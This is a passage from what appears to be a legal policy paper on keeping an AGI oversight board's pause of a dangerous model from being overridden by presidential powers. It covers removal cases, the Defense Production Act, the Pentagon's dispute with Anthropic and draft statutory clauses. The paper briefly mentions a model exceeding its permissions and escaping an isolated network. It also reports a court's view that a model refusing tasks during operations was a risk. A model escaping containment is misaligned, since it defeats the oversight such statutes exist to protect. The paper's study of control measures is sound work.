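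But Congress also set two conditions. If judges cannot review whether managing public land is national security work, the conditions have no effect, and a president could exclude the whole civil service. On the text alone, the president probably does make the determination, as the government argues, but he probably got it wrong for at least some of these agencies, as the unions argue. Under the D.C. Circuit's test, the unions must show more than that he was wrong.

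### The same exception in an AGI statute

An AGI statute that borrowed this wording might read:

> The President may exclude any system from this title if the President determines that national security is a primary function of the system and that this title cannot be applied to it consistently with national security requirements.

The phrase "a primary function" would cover almost any advanced model, because the same model can help with tax returns and find flaws in an enemy's software. A government AGI project would qualify from the start. In the blackout example, the president could exempt the model from the statute with a two-sentence order, without declaring an emergency. That would end the board's pause, and government lawyers would argue that the board had also lost its right to sue.

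The exclusion would also defeat the protections drafted against other emergency laws. A clause forbidding the use of IEEPA against a pause order has no effect if the order no longer exists.

The safest choice is to have no such exception. But a president may refuse to sign a bill without one, and some military uses raise problems of secrecy and command. If Congress has to include an exception, it can use much tighter wording than it did in 1978.

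One improvement would be a definition that judges can apply. In *Cole v. Young* (1956), a case about a food and drug inspector dismissed as a security risk, the Supreme Court read "national security" in a federal employment law to cover only activities "directly concerned with the protection of the Nation from internal subversion or foreign aggression." The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress could put a similar definition in the labor law. This would make the Food and Drug Administration hard to exclude, but it would not protect the board, because using a model to repel a foreign attack on the grid would easily meet the definition. The AGI statute should instead use a test based on who operates the model and on whose computers, which a judge can check without assessing the threat.

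The statute should also require the president to make written findings, supported by evidence, on why the operation needs the model and why a classified hearing before the board would not work. Friedman and the Ninth Circuit reached opposite conclusions from the same fact sheet, so findings will help only if the statute also tells judges how closely to examine them.

The 1978 law already contains a template for case-by-case decisions. Section 7112(b)(6) keeps individual employees out of a bargaining unit if their security work "directly affects national security." The Defense Department's *National Security Exclusions* (DCPAS, 2024) describes a three-part test for this, and the FLRA settles disputes between the agency and the union. This process is slower than a presidential order, but the agency has to justify each exclusion. An AI statute should likewise require a separate order to exempt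 each model. Otherwise a president could list every paused model in one document, much as Trump listed the offices of the Foreign Service.

A time limit would also matter, because Carter's 1979 order is still in force and Trump's orders amended it. An exemption for a paused model should lapse within days or weeks, and the Campbell orders suggest that the president should not be able to renew it alone.

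Choosing the reviewer is harder. The board would again be judging a challenge to its own order, and a president might already have replaced its members. A court is a better choice if the statute also sets the standard of review. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about security clearances, the Supreme Court wrote that courts are reluctant to intrude on military and national security affairs unless Congress "specifically has provided otherwise." That leaves room for Congress to call for closer judicial review.

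Congress has expanded judicial review of national-security decisions before. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges handling requests under the Freedom of Information Act could not question whether the executive had classified a document properly. The next year Congress amended the act over President Ford's veto, letting judges examine classified documents in private and decide for themselves whether the classification was proper. Judges still usually accept the government's explanation, so a statutory standard of review will probably reduce deference without ending it.

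With these changes, an exception might read:

> The President may exempt a system from a pause order only if the armed forces or an intelligence agency operates it on computers with no connection to a civilian network. Each exemption order must name one system and state the facts that require its use. The exemption order expires after 30 days unless a court extends it. The Board may sue to challenge the exemption order, and the court shall decide anew whether the facts satisfy this section.

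The president could not use this clause to put the paused model on the utilities' networks. It would let the military run the model on its own isolated computers, where his constitutional claim is strongest, which would make it harder for him to argue that the statute prevents him from commanding the armed forces. The clause still carries some risk, because a model that exceeded its permissions could escape an isolated network before the 30 days were over.

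## The dismissed inspectors general and Trump v. Slaughter

The board's right to sue offers little protection if the president can dismiss the members who would use it. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the legally required notice. A judge found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal, on reasoning that covers most regulatory commissions. That ruling may threaten an AGI oversight board more than any emergency power does, because a president would not need an emergency to dismiss the board's members.

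### Notice without a consequence

Inspectors general investigate fraud, waste and other wrongdoing inside federal agencies, and they usually stay on when a new president takes office. Since 2008, a president who wants to dismiss one has had to give both houses of Congress written reasons at least 30 days beforehand. During his first term Trump met this rule by citing little more than a loss of confidence. In 2022 Congress therefore required "the substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons," as Law & Crime reported, but the amendment does not void a dismissal that lacks them.

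On January 24, 2025, the White House sent 17 inspectors general the same two-sentence email, which cited "changing priorities." They included all but two of the inspectors general at cabinet agencies, according to The Independent's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* (2025). Agency heads then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* records. The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee asked Trump for the notice and reasons he had not given, but eight months later he had not replied.

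Eight of the officials sued, and Judge Ana Reyes ruled on September 24, 2025. "President Trump violated the IGA. That much is obvious," she wrote of the Inspector General Act, according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. But she declined to reinstate them because reinstatement required irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award of money could not repair, and she held that losing 30 days in office did not qualify. If she put them back, Trump could send Congress the notice and dismiss them again a month later, and he might place them on leave in the meantime.

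Reyes put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on the president's removal power. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, which could still result in back pay for the officials. She has not decided whether the notice rule is constitutional. The government argues that the president need not wait 30 days after giving notice. Under that reading, the rule would require him only to send a letter.

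Congress had required the president to give notice, much as the National Emergencies Act requires him to report, but had not specified what happens if he doesn't. The notice was also for Congress's benefit, while the plaintiffs were officials who had themselves lost a month's work. A member of the AGI oversight board would lose the same month, but the board might vote during it on whether to release the paused model. The AGI statute should therefore treat the loss of the member's vote as the harm, so that a judge does not weigh only the lost salary.

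### The end of *Humphrey's Executor*

Until 2026, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) gave members of many federal boards stronger protection from dismissal than inspectors general had. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court ruled against Roosevelt, reasoning that the commission's work was "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative," so its members used no part of the executive power and did not have to answer to the president.

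In March 2025, Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of the permitted causes for removal and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter won in the trial court, but on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed that judgment by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

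Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who can answer for how officials use it only if he can dismiss them. He found that the FTC exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own hearings, and sues in federal court. The Court left the outer limits of executive power undefined because it did not consider the case close.

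Justice Sotomayor's dissent, which Justices Kagan and Jackson joined, pointed out that Congress had created independent commissions since 1887 and that the Constitution has no provision on dismissing such officials. Roberts replied that long practice had not saved the legislative veto in *Chadha* either. The historical dispute is real, but a drafter has to plan around the position of the six-justice majority.

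An AGI oversight board would fall well inside the majority's description because it would issue binding orders to companies, decide whether their evidence justified lifting a pause, and go to court to enforce its decisions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the closest existing model for the board, has similar powers, so its members have probably lost their protection from removal too.

Limiting the board to a government project would probably not protect its members from removal, even though Roberts described executive power as carrying out a mandate "against private parties." A board that orders the Energy Department to stop a training run supervises the president's own subordinates, which is even closer to the control the Court reserved for him.

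### Who may still have protection

On the same day, the Supreme Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) to keep Lisa Cook on the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025, alleging that she might have made false statements on mortgage documents. Her term runs to 2038, and the law allows dismissal only "for cause."

Although the Federal Reserve Act does not mention notice, the Court held that a fixed term combined with dismissal "for cause" carries an old common-law right to notice and a chance to respond. Cook was entitled at least to an explanation of the evidence, a way to answer it and a deadline for doing so. Trump could not make a final decision until she had them, and the trial court could protect her in office while the case continued.

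An implied notice rule kept Cook in her job as a Federal Reserve governor, but an express one did not save the inspectors general's jobs. A president needs adequate cause to remove a governor, so a hearing might change the result. The president can dismiss an inspector general for almost any reason, so notice only delays the dismissal.

The board could not copy Cook's protection. The Court upheld it because the Federal Reserve follows the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had shielded from presidential control, and AI has no comparable tradition. Sotomayor objected in *Slaughter* that the majority had not explained why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape its rule. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Justice Thomas would have struck down the Federal Reserve's protection as well.

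Other bodies may also fall outside the rule. The *Slaughter* opinion accepts that Congress can create independent agencies to help with its own work, as long as they use no executive power. It leaves open whether the rule covers judges on specialized courts, such as the Tax Court, who lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges, or inferior officers, who work under the supervision of a more senior official.

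After *Slaughter*, Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the Justice Department had unlawfully fired Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, without cause. The Pulse of NH's *Judge rules Trump DOJ 'unlawfully' fired Maurene Comey* reports that he awarded her back pay and wrote that *Slaughter* did not apply to inferior officers. The department plans to appeal.

### Displacing the board without an emergency

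Suppose the board has five seats and needs two thirds of its serving members to lift a pause. On the night of the blackout, three members are willing to release the model and two refuse. The president dismisses the two by email, and the other three lift the pause before morning. He has not declared an emergency or used the sanctions law, so clauses that limit those powers do not apply. He might not have to dismiss anyone, because, as the Court observed in *Cook*, officials who can lose their jobs over any alleged misstep will have that in mind when they vote.

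*Slaughter* did not give the president power to ignore the statute. Roberts cited *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, as proof that a president "is not all powerful." If Congress prohibits anyone from using a paused model without the board's approval, the president would still need that approval after dismissing its members. Government lawyers would argue that the president may grant it himself, because approving a model is an executive act. That argument is untested because the Court decided only who may dismiss officials.

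Justice Gorsuch asked in his concurrence whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power had it known that presidents would control them. A Congress that creates the board in 2027 will know that presidents can control it. It should therefore assume that the president will eventually control any discretion it gives the board to release a model, and should write the conditions for release into the statute.

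Congress should also not add "for cause" protection in the hope that the Court will change its mind. A developer whose model has been paused could challenge the board's orders by arguing that the protection is invalid. In earlier cases the justices struck down only the limit on dismissal and kept the rest of the law, but *Slaughter* left for another case whether the rest survives. If Congress does include such a limit, the statute should provide that the board's powers and the ban on using paused models remain in force if a court strikes the limit down.

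### Vacancies and a default against release

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests two responses that do not restrict dismissal. Congress could set a quorum, a minimum number of members who must be present before an agency acts. It could also require a supermajority vote, which on a board balanced between the parties would require the support of at least one member of the minority party.

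Both depend on how the statute counts votes. If it requires a share of the serving members, each dismissal lowers the number of votes needed. Requiring four votes on a five-seat board, however many seats are filled, would have stopped the release in the example. But a quorum rule can also help a president who wants an agency to do nothing. When Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, he left it without the three members it needs to decide cases. A president could just as easily disable a board that had to vote before it could stop a dangerous model.

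The quorum therefore needs a default that nothing proceeds without approval. The wording might be:

> No person may put a paused system into use unless four members of the Board, each confirmed by the Senate, vote to release it. Vacancies do not reduce this number. No person may serve as an acting member. A vacancy that results from a dismissal is not a failure of the Board to act.

The last sentence prevents the president from triggering an override by dismissing the board's members, which he could do if the statute allowed one whenever the board could not convene or missed its deadline. Naming alternates in advance would not solve this problem, because he could dismiss them too.

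The ban on acting members matters because the Vacancies Act, which governs temporary appointments, excludes members of boards that run independent agencies but might allow acting members on a board inside a department. Unlike the inspector general law, the act also specifies a consequence for violations. In March 2026 a judge declared void Kari Lake's actions as acting head of the U.S. Agency for Global Media, including mass layoffs, because she had held the post in violation of the act. Law & Crime's *Kari Lake recycles losing Trump DOJ arguments and gets smacked down* dates her asserted tenure from July 31 to November 19, 2025. Voiding a model's release months later would do much less good than voiding layoffs.

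The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned procedural rules that apply generally to agencies, but the clause's voting rule applies to only one board, and the government would call it a disguised limit on dismissal. That argument looks weak, since the rule keeps nobody in office. The requirement of Senate confirmation is more vulnerable, because the Constitution lets a president fill vacancies temporarily while the Senate is in recess, and a court might not let Congress deny those appointees a vote.

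The clause would also only delay a determined president. By late September 2025, eight months after firing the inspectors general, Trump had nominated replacements at five of the eight agencies in the lawsuit, and the Senate had confirmed one. A similar delay would outlast most blackouts, but a president whose party controls the Senate could eventually fill the board with loyal members. In the meantime, an Attorney General could promise not to enforce the ban, as happened with TikTok.

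The default has a drawback even when the president has done nothing wrong. If the statute also required approval for new models, a Senate that refused to confirm anyone could halt the industry. Congress could reduce that risk by applying the four-vote rule only to models the board has already paused.

### Congress's own agencies, the courts and protected staff

Congress could assign some oversight work to a congressional body such as the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot dismiss. *Slaughter* does not rule this out, and it repeats an older distinction between the power to sue, which is executive, and investigative powers that help Congress legislate. A congressional body could inspect and test models and publish its findings.

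The Government Accountability Office could not issue the pause. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court struck down a law under which the Comptroller General, who heads that office, calculated budget cuts that the president then had to carry out. Requiring a congressional inspector's certificate before a model could be released would raise the same problem. A president could not dismiss such an inspector to stop a report, but the report would not be legally binding.

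A second possibility is to require an order from an ordinary federal judge, who has life tenure. The surveillance court already approves wiretaps in secret and at short notice, and under the AGI statute a judge could decide whether a company had met the conditions attached to a pause. Those conditions would have to be specific, such as producing a particular test result, because courts may refuse to decide policy questions like whether the country should accept the risk of releasing a model. Judges might also defer to the president's account of the attack.

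A special court with expert judges on fixed terms would know more about AI, but its independence would depend on a question that *Slaughter* left open. Sotomayor doubted that such courts could survive the majority's reasoning, because that reasoning treats decisions in an agency's own hearings as executive.

Congress could also protect the engineers. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, and Furman's ruling suggests that such staff can still have civil-service protection. But an official whom the president can dismiss would supervise them and could reverse the halt. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court required that a Senate-confirmed official be able to review decisions by the patent office's judges, so Congress probably could not make an engineer's decision final. The protection would still let engineers record a danger and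 testify about it without losing their jobs.

### Notice as a condition

The inspector general law could have made notice a condition of dismissal. A similar clause for the board might provide that no dismissal takes effect until 30 days after the president has sent written reasons to Congress and the board, and that the member keeps full access and a vote until then. A judge would no longer have to decide whether losing those 30 days was irreparable harm, because the member would still legally hold the office.

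After *Slaughter*, requiring a month's notice before removal is probably the weakest of the partial answers. The majority wrote that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle" a president with officials "with whom he cannot work," and a notice requirement would do that for a month. The government already argues that the notice period for inspectors general, who mostly investigate and report, does not bind the president. Its case would be stronger for board members who issue binding orders.

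It would be safer to attach the condition to the model:

> If the President dismisses a member of the Board, no person may put a paused system into use until 30 days after the President publishes the dismissal and the reasons for it. A release that breaches this section is void.

The president could then replace the member immediately, and only the release would have to wait. The clause covers dismissals but not resignations, because otherwise a member who expected to lose a vote could resign to block the release. Government lawyers would say that Congress was punishing the president for using a constitutional power. Congress could answer that it was regulating a dangerous product just after a change in the body that checks it.

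Publication also fits the majority's reasoning. Roberts defended at-will dismissal by arguing that the public should know whom to blame when officials use power badly. Voters cannot know this if the president removes the members by email and the White House classifies the release, so a secret briefing for a few congressional leaders should not count as publication. Some of the reasons may be classified, so the statute could let the president publish a summary and give the full version to the judge who hears the challenge.

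## The Defense Production Act and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A president who could not get a model released through the board could send a priority contract under the Defense Production Act of 1950 to the company that built it, without declaring an emergency. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, because the company would not drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon instead labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about that label, under two different laws.

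### What the Act allows

Title I of the Act lets the president require any person he finds capable of the work to accept a contract that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense," and to perform it before other contracts. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which could include data center time.

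The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists two more findings that the president must make: that a material is scarce and critical, and that the military cannot otherwise get it without serious hardship in the civilian market. But the text of section 101(b) requires those findings only when the government controls the general distribution of a material, so an order to one company for one service would probably not need them.

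Title VII lets the president demand information from any person as necessary, "in his discretion," to administer the Act. The Act also let presidents requisition property until Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. Requisition was one of the statutory options Truman did not use when he seized the steel mills. Without that power, the president cannot take over a company under the Act, though he can still give it orders.

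Recent presidents have mostly used the Act to spend money. Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* describes an October 2026 memo that made federal financing possible for oil projects. But the first Trump administration and the Biden administration used priority contracts for vaccines, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency allocated scarce medical supplies during the pandemic.

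Presidents delegate these powers to departments. In September, Trump let the Interior and Energy departments each use some of the Act's energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). The order in the blackout example might therefore come from a cabinet secretary, so the exclusion clause would have to bind cabinet secretaries too.

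### The reporting order of 2023

The federal government has used the Act on AI developers once, to get information. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report on the training, their protections against model theft, and the results of their safety tests. Congress had passed no law requiring such reports, so Biden relied on the Act's information power. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel developers to report.

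In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025.

Critics had objected that Congress wrote the information power to help the government manage defense production, and that Biden was using it to regulate a new industry. No court appears to have ruled on that objection. On the first day in office, a new president can revoke a reporting duty that rests on an executive order, which is a good reason to put the board's inspection powers in a statute. A later administration could also cite Biden's order as a precedent for applying the Act to AI. Government lawyers might even argue that the "information" they can demand includes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That would be a very broad reading of the word, but a government that held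 the weights could run the model without the company.

### An Act that keeps expiring

Most of the Act's powers were set to expire on December 11, 2026. They had lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived them in November until January 30, 2026. The annual defense law then extended them to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding law that Trump signed on September 2 set the December 11 date, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). No further renewal had appeared by December 4.

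A drafter should not count on the Act lapsing. Congress has renewed its provisions at least 53 times since 1950, and the Act preserves contracts the government made under it before an expiry date. Four sections never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2025 edition of *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. One of them is section 707, which protects companies from damages and penalties for obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

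The House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 in April for H.R. 7688, a longer renewal that would run to September 2031. The bill would let the president use Title I only to address a national emergency, a disaster declared under the Stafford Act (the main disaster-relief law) or a public health emergency. Its sponsor, Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio, offered it again in June as an amendment to the House defense bill (House Rules Committee, 2026). The Senate had no companion bill as of August.

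### What the Pentagon threatened and what it did

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes," arguing in effect that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do and that a supplier should not add its own rules. Anthropic was worried partly because few laws cover these uses. Forethought points out that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and that the department could rescind it at any time.

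On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until that Friday to agree. In a public statement two days later, Amodei said the department had threatened to drop Anthropic from its systems, label it a supply-chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. He called the last two threats contradictory, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential.

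On February 27 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the same day that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. His formal determination of March 3 was narrower, barring Anthropic's products from the supply chain for Pentagon contracts, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

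There is no public sign that the government ever sent Anthropic a priority or allocation order. The Pentagon had less need for one because OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. A president in the blackout example might have no second supplier, and therefore a stronger reason to use the Act than Hegseth had.

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, neither of which requires an emergency declaration. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of supply-chain risk. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives similar powers to agencies across the government. Anthropic challenged his use of the two laws in separate courts.

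Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled in August that the government had acted unlawfully under section 3252. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" and had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

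On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation, two to one. Anthropic had argued that the department exceeded its authority, punished it for its speech and denied it due process. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work, according to Huamani's Associated Press report, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). As evidence, the department cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

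The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and no reason to doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions." But it read FASCSA as not requiring a bad motive, so the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The statutes give this reading some support, since Section 3252 refers to what "an adversary" may do, while FASCSA refers to "any person." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that FASCSA does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions." Her reading also has textual support, since FASCSA's definition of the risk begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and Anthropic had told its customer openly what Claude would not do.

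According to Steptoe, the majority also held that courts should resolve ambiguity in the government's favor because of the national-security stakes. Two weeks earlier, in the Campbell case, other judges of the same court had refused to defer to the Energy Secretary in that way. But the government would present almost any override of the board as a matter of national security.

Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the petition. The government replied in November that the case raised no broadly significant legal question, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC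 Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided yet. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' Pentagon work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

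### Could the Act release a paused model?

No court has decided whether a priority order can cover an AI model. In the blackout example, suppose the Energy Secretary sends the company a priority contract to run the paused model on the grid operators' networks. The Act's definition of "national defense" includes "critical infrastructure protection and restoration," which fits this job almost exactly. The company has already built the model, so it would not have to build anything new.

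Anthropic would have had a better defense on that point. If the Pentagon had wanted only the existing Claude under looser contract terms, a priority order might have been enough. But if removing the safeguards meant retraining the model, the government would have been making a company design a different product under a power to decide which customer comes first.

The board's best argument would be that a priority contract changes the order in which a company does its work but does not make unlawful work lawful. Section 101 has no clause saying that it applies notwithstanding other laws. A chemical plant with a priority order still needs its permits, and when Congress wanted emergency electricity orders to excuse companies from environmental penalties, it had to pass a provision to that effect in 2015. The board could add that a company forbidden to run a model is not "capable" of performing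 a contract to run it. The government would answer that "capable" refers to technical ability.

The Commerce Department's regulations also let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. But only the company can use that defense, and a developer that wanted its model back in service would not use it.

Section 707 is then the larger problem. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), a case about the makers of Agent Orange, the Supreme Court treated the section as a defense to liability for companies acting under the Act. Even if the board had the better reading of section 101, it might be unable to fine the company, because the company could claim this protection even after a judge had declared the order invalid. Without the threat of a penalty, the company could switch on the model immediately.

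### Why an exclusion tied to emergencies would fail

Suppose the AGI statute contained this clause:

> During a national emergency declared by the President, no emergency power authorizes any person to put into use a system that the Board has paused.

The clause would not stop the Energy Secretary. The government's lawyers would argue that a priority order is an ordinary procurement power and that no one had declared an emergency over the blackout. The board could reply that dozens of emergencies are always in force, including one over the bulk-power system, so the condition is always met. The board might win on that half of the clause, but the words "emergency power" would still exclude the Defense Production Act.

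H.R. 7688 would close only part of this gap. It would make Title I depend on a declaration, and a priority order issued under a national emergency would look much more like an emergency power. But the president could make a declaration under the Stafford Act instead, or the health secretary could declare a public health emergency if hospitals lost power. Neither is a "national emergency declared by the President." The bill also would not delay a president for long, because he could cite the August declaration on the bulk-power system, which would already be in place.

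The exclusion should therefore apply whether or not anyone has declared anything, and Congress should put it in the Defense Production Act itself:

> Nothing in this Act authorizes any person to require or perform a contract, allocate a service or facility, or obtain information in order to put into use a system that the Board has paused, whether or not the President has declared an emergency. Section 707 does not protect a person who puts such a system into use.

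Putting the clause there would also mean that a simple date change renews the exclusion along with the powers it limits. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of the stopgap, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), renewed the Act that way, by replacing one date with another. The second sentence should also appear in the AGI statute, because section 707 is permanent while the exclusion might lapse with Title I.

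### Other powers that need no national emergency

The Defense Production Act lapsed in October 1990, as the United States prepared for the Gulf War, and was not restored until August 1991. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush issued an order delegating older powers to place compulsory orders with industry. An administration that could not use the Defense Production Act would look for a similar substitute. The main candidates follow.

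| Power | What triggers it | What an official could try to do |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act, section 18 | The president determines that national security requires prompt delivery of articles Congress has funded for the armed forces | Order the model as an "article," and take over a facility whose owner refuses |
| Industrial mobilization law in the military code | War, or the president's view that war is imminent | Order products from a company, and take over a plant that refuses |
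| Federal Power Act, section 215A | The president identifies a "grid security emergency" in writing | Order grid operators to connect to the model, for 15 days at a time |
| Section 1498 of the judicial code | None | Use patented or copyrighted material without a license, leaving the owner to sue for payment |
| FASCSA and section 3252 | An official finds a supply-chain risk | Shut a company that obeys the board out of government work |

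Section 215A is the closest fit to the blackout. Congress added it in 2015 for cyberattacks and similar threats to the grid, and the Energy Secretary can act under it without notice or a hearing. The order would go to the utilities rather than the developer, so a ban on developers alone would not cover it. Section 1498 matters if the government already has a copy of the model on its own computers. It does not override other laws, but under it the company could no longer object as the owner.

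The clause should also cover electricity orders under section 202(c), the Communications Act's power over wire networks, the Insurrection Act, and any power to waive other laws. It should forbid the result in general terms and then list these statutes after the word "including." Naming them would make it harder to argue that Congress had overlooked one. Since the clause would restrict only the release of a paused model, the Pentagon could still use FASCSA to keep a dangerous foreign model out of its systems.

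### Pressure on a company that obeys

The procurement laws cannot force a company to release a model, but they can make refusing expensive. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a company that declined to supply a paused model could pose a supply-chain risk whatever its motive, because the department would be relying on a supplier that might withhold a tool during an operation.

Such a company would have a stronger case than Anthropic, whose limits came from its own terms and not from a statute. A contract for "all lawful purposes" would not entitle the Pentagon to a model that the law forbade anyone to use. Even so, the company might prefer to avoid a fight and lobby the board to lift its pause. The statute could remove some of that pressure:

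> No agency may exclude or penalize a person, in whole or in part, for conduct that a Board order required. An agency may decline to buy a system while the system is paused.

The wording depends on what the board required, so a judge would not have to decide why an official acted, which was the basis of Lin's finding. Under the second sentence, the Pentagon could still buy something else, as it is entitled to do, but it could not also ban the company's other models or tell contractors to drop them.

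Officials could still find an unrelated reason to end a contract, and the company would have to prove the connection. It would at least have a strong reason to sue, as Anthropic did within days of the March determination.

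## Writing the clauses: a draft section tested against the cases

The table compares the nine laws and disputes by the protection each relied on and what happened to it.

| Case | Protection | Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | Yearly expiry, and a vote of Congress to end an emergency | Votes on the border wall (2019) and tariffs (2025–26) | The emergencies continued | The president can veto the vote and renew by notice |
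| ARTICLE ONE and REPUBLIC Acts | Expiry after 30 days unless Congress approves | Committee votes in 2024 | Neither chamber voted | Leaders had little reason to spend floor time on them |
| Sanctions law (IEEPA) | A list of subjects the president may not regulate | Lawsuits over TikTok (2020) and tariffs (2025–26) | TikTok won in nine days, the importers after most of a year | The list covers information but not tariffs |
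| Surveillance law (FISA) | Exclusivity clause | Wiretaps from 2001 | No ruling against the program survived appeal | A looser phrase elsewhere in the Act, secrecy and immunity |
| Border wall | Spending limits and environmental laws | Transfers of military money from 2019, and waivers up to 2026 | Construction went ahead | Challengers had no clear right to sue, and a "notwithstanding" clause displaced the other laws |
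| Campbell power plant | 90-day limit on emergency orders | Seven orders in a row | A court struck down the first after it had expired, and the plant stayed open | The official who issued an order could renew it |
| Federal labor law | Two conditions on a national-security exception | The March 2025 order | Most exclusions remain in effect | The president makes the finding and judges defer to it |
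| Inspectors general and the FTC | Notice before dismissal, or dismissal only for cause | Dismissals in 2025 | Nobody returned to office | The notice law set no consequence, and the Supreme Court rejected the for-cause rule |
| Defense Production Act | None for AI | The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic in 2026 | Anthropic kept its limits and lost Pentagon business | The Act needs no declared emergency, and procurement laws gave the Pentagon other leverage |

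Challengers won rulings on what a statute meant in the TikTok, tariff and Campbell cases, and Anthropic won one of its two cases. They all had a recognized way into court, and most could ask a judge what a word covered instead of how serious a threat was. Nine cases are too few to prove a rule, and TikTok was lucky that the government's memorandum listed videos among its targets. But the defeats fit the same explanation. The inspectors general and the opponents of the wall transfers had good arguments about the text, and they lost because they had no clear right to enforce it or because the law attached no consequence to a breach.

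A draft for the AGI oversight board should therefore give lawsuits and consequences at least as much attention as the ban itself. The block quotations below are illustrative and assume a five-member board that can pause a system at any time, even without an emergency.

### The ban and the laws it limits

> (a) No law authorizes any officer of the United States or of a State, including the President, to put a paused system into use, or to require or permit another person to do so, except under subsection (c). This subsection applies whether or not anyone has declared an emergency. The powers it limits include those under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (50 U.S.C. 1701 et seq.), the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4501 et seq.), sections 202(c) and 215A of the Federal Power Act (16 U.S.C. 824a(c) and 824o-1), section 706 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 606), the Insurrection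 Act (10 U.S.C. 251–255), and the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. 4801 et seq.), and any power to waive legal requirements.

The first sentence is the catch-all for any law that the list misses.

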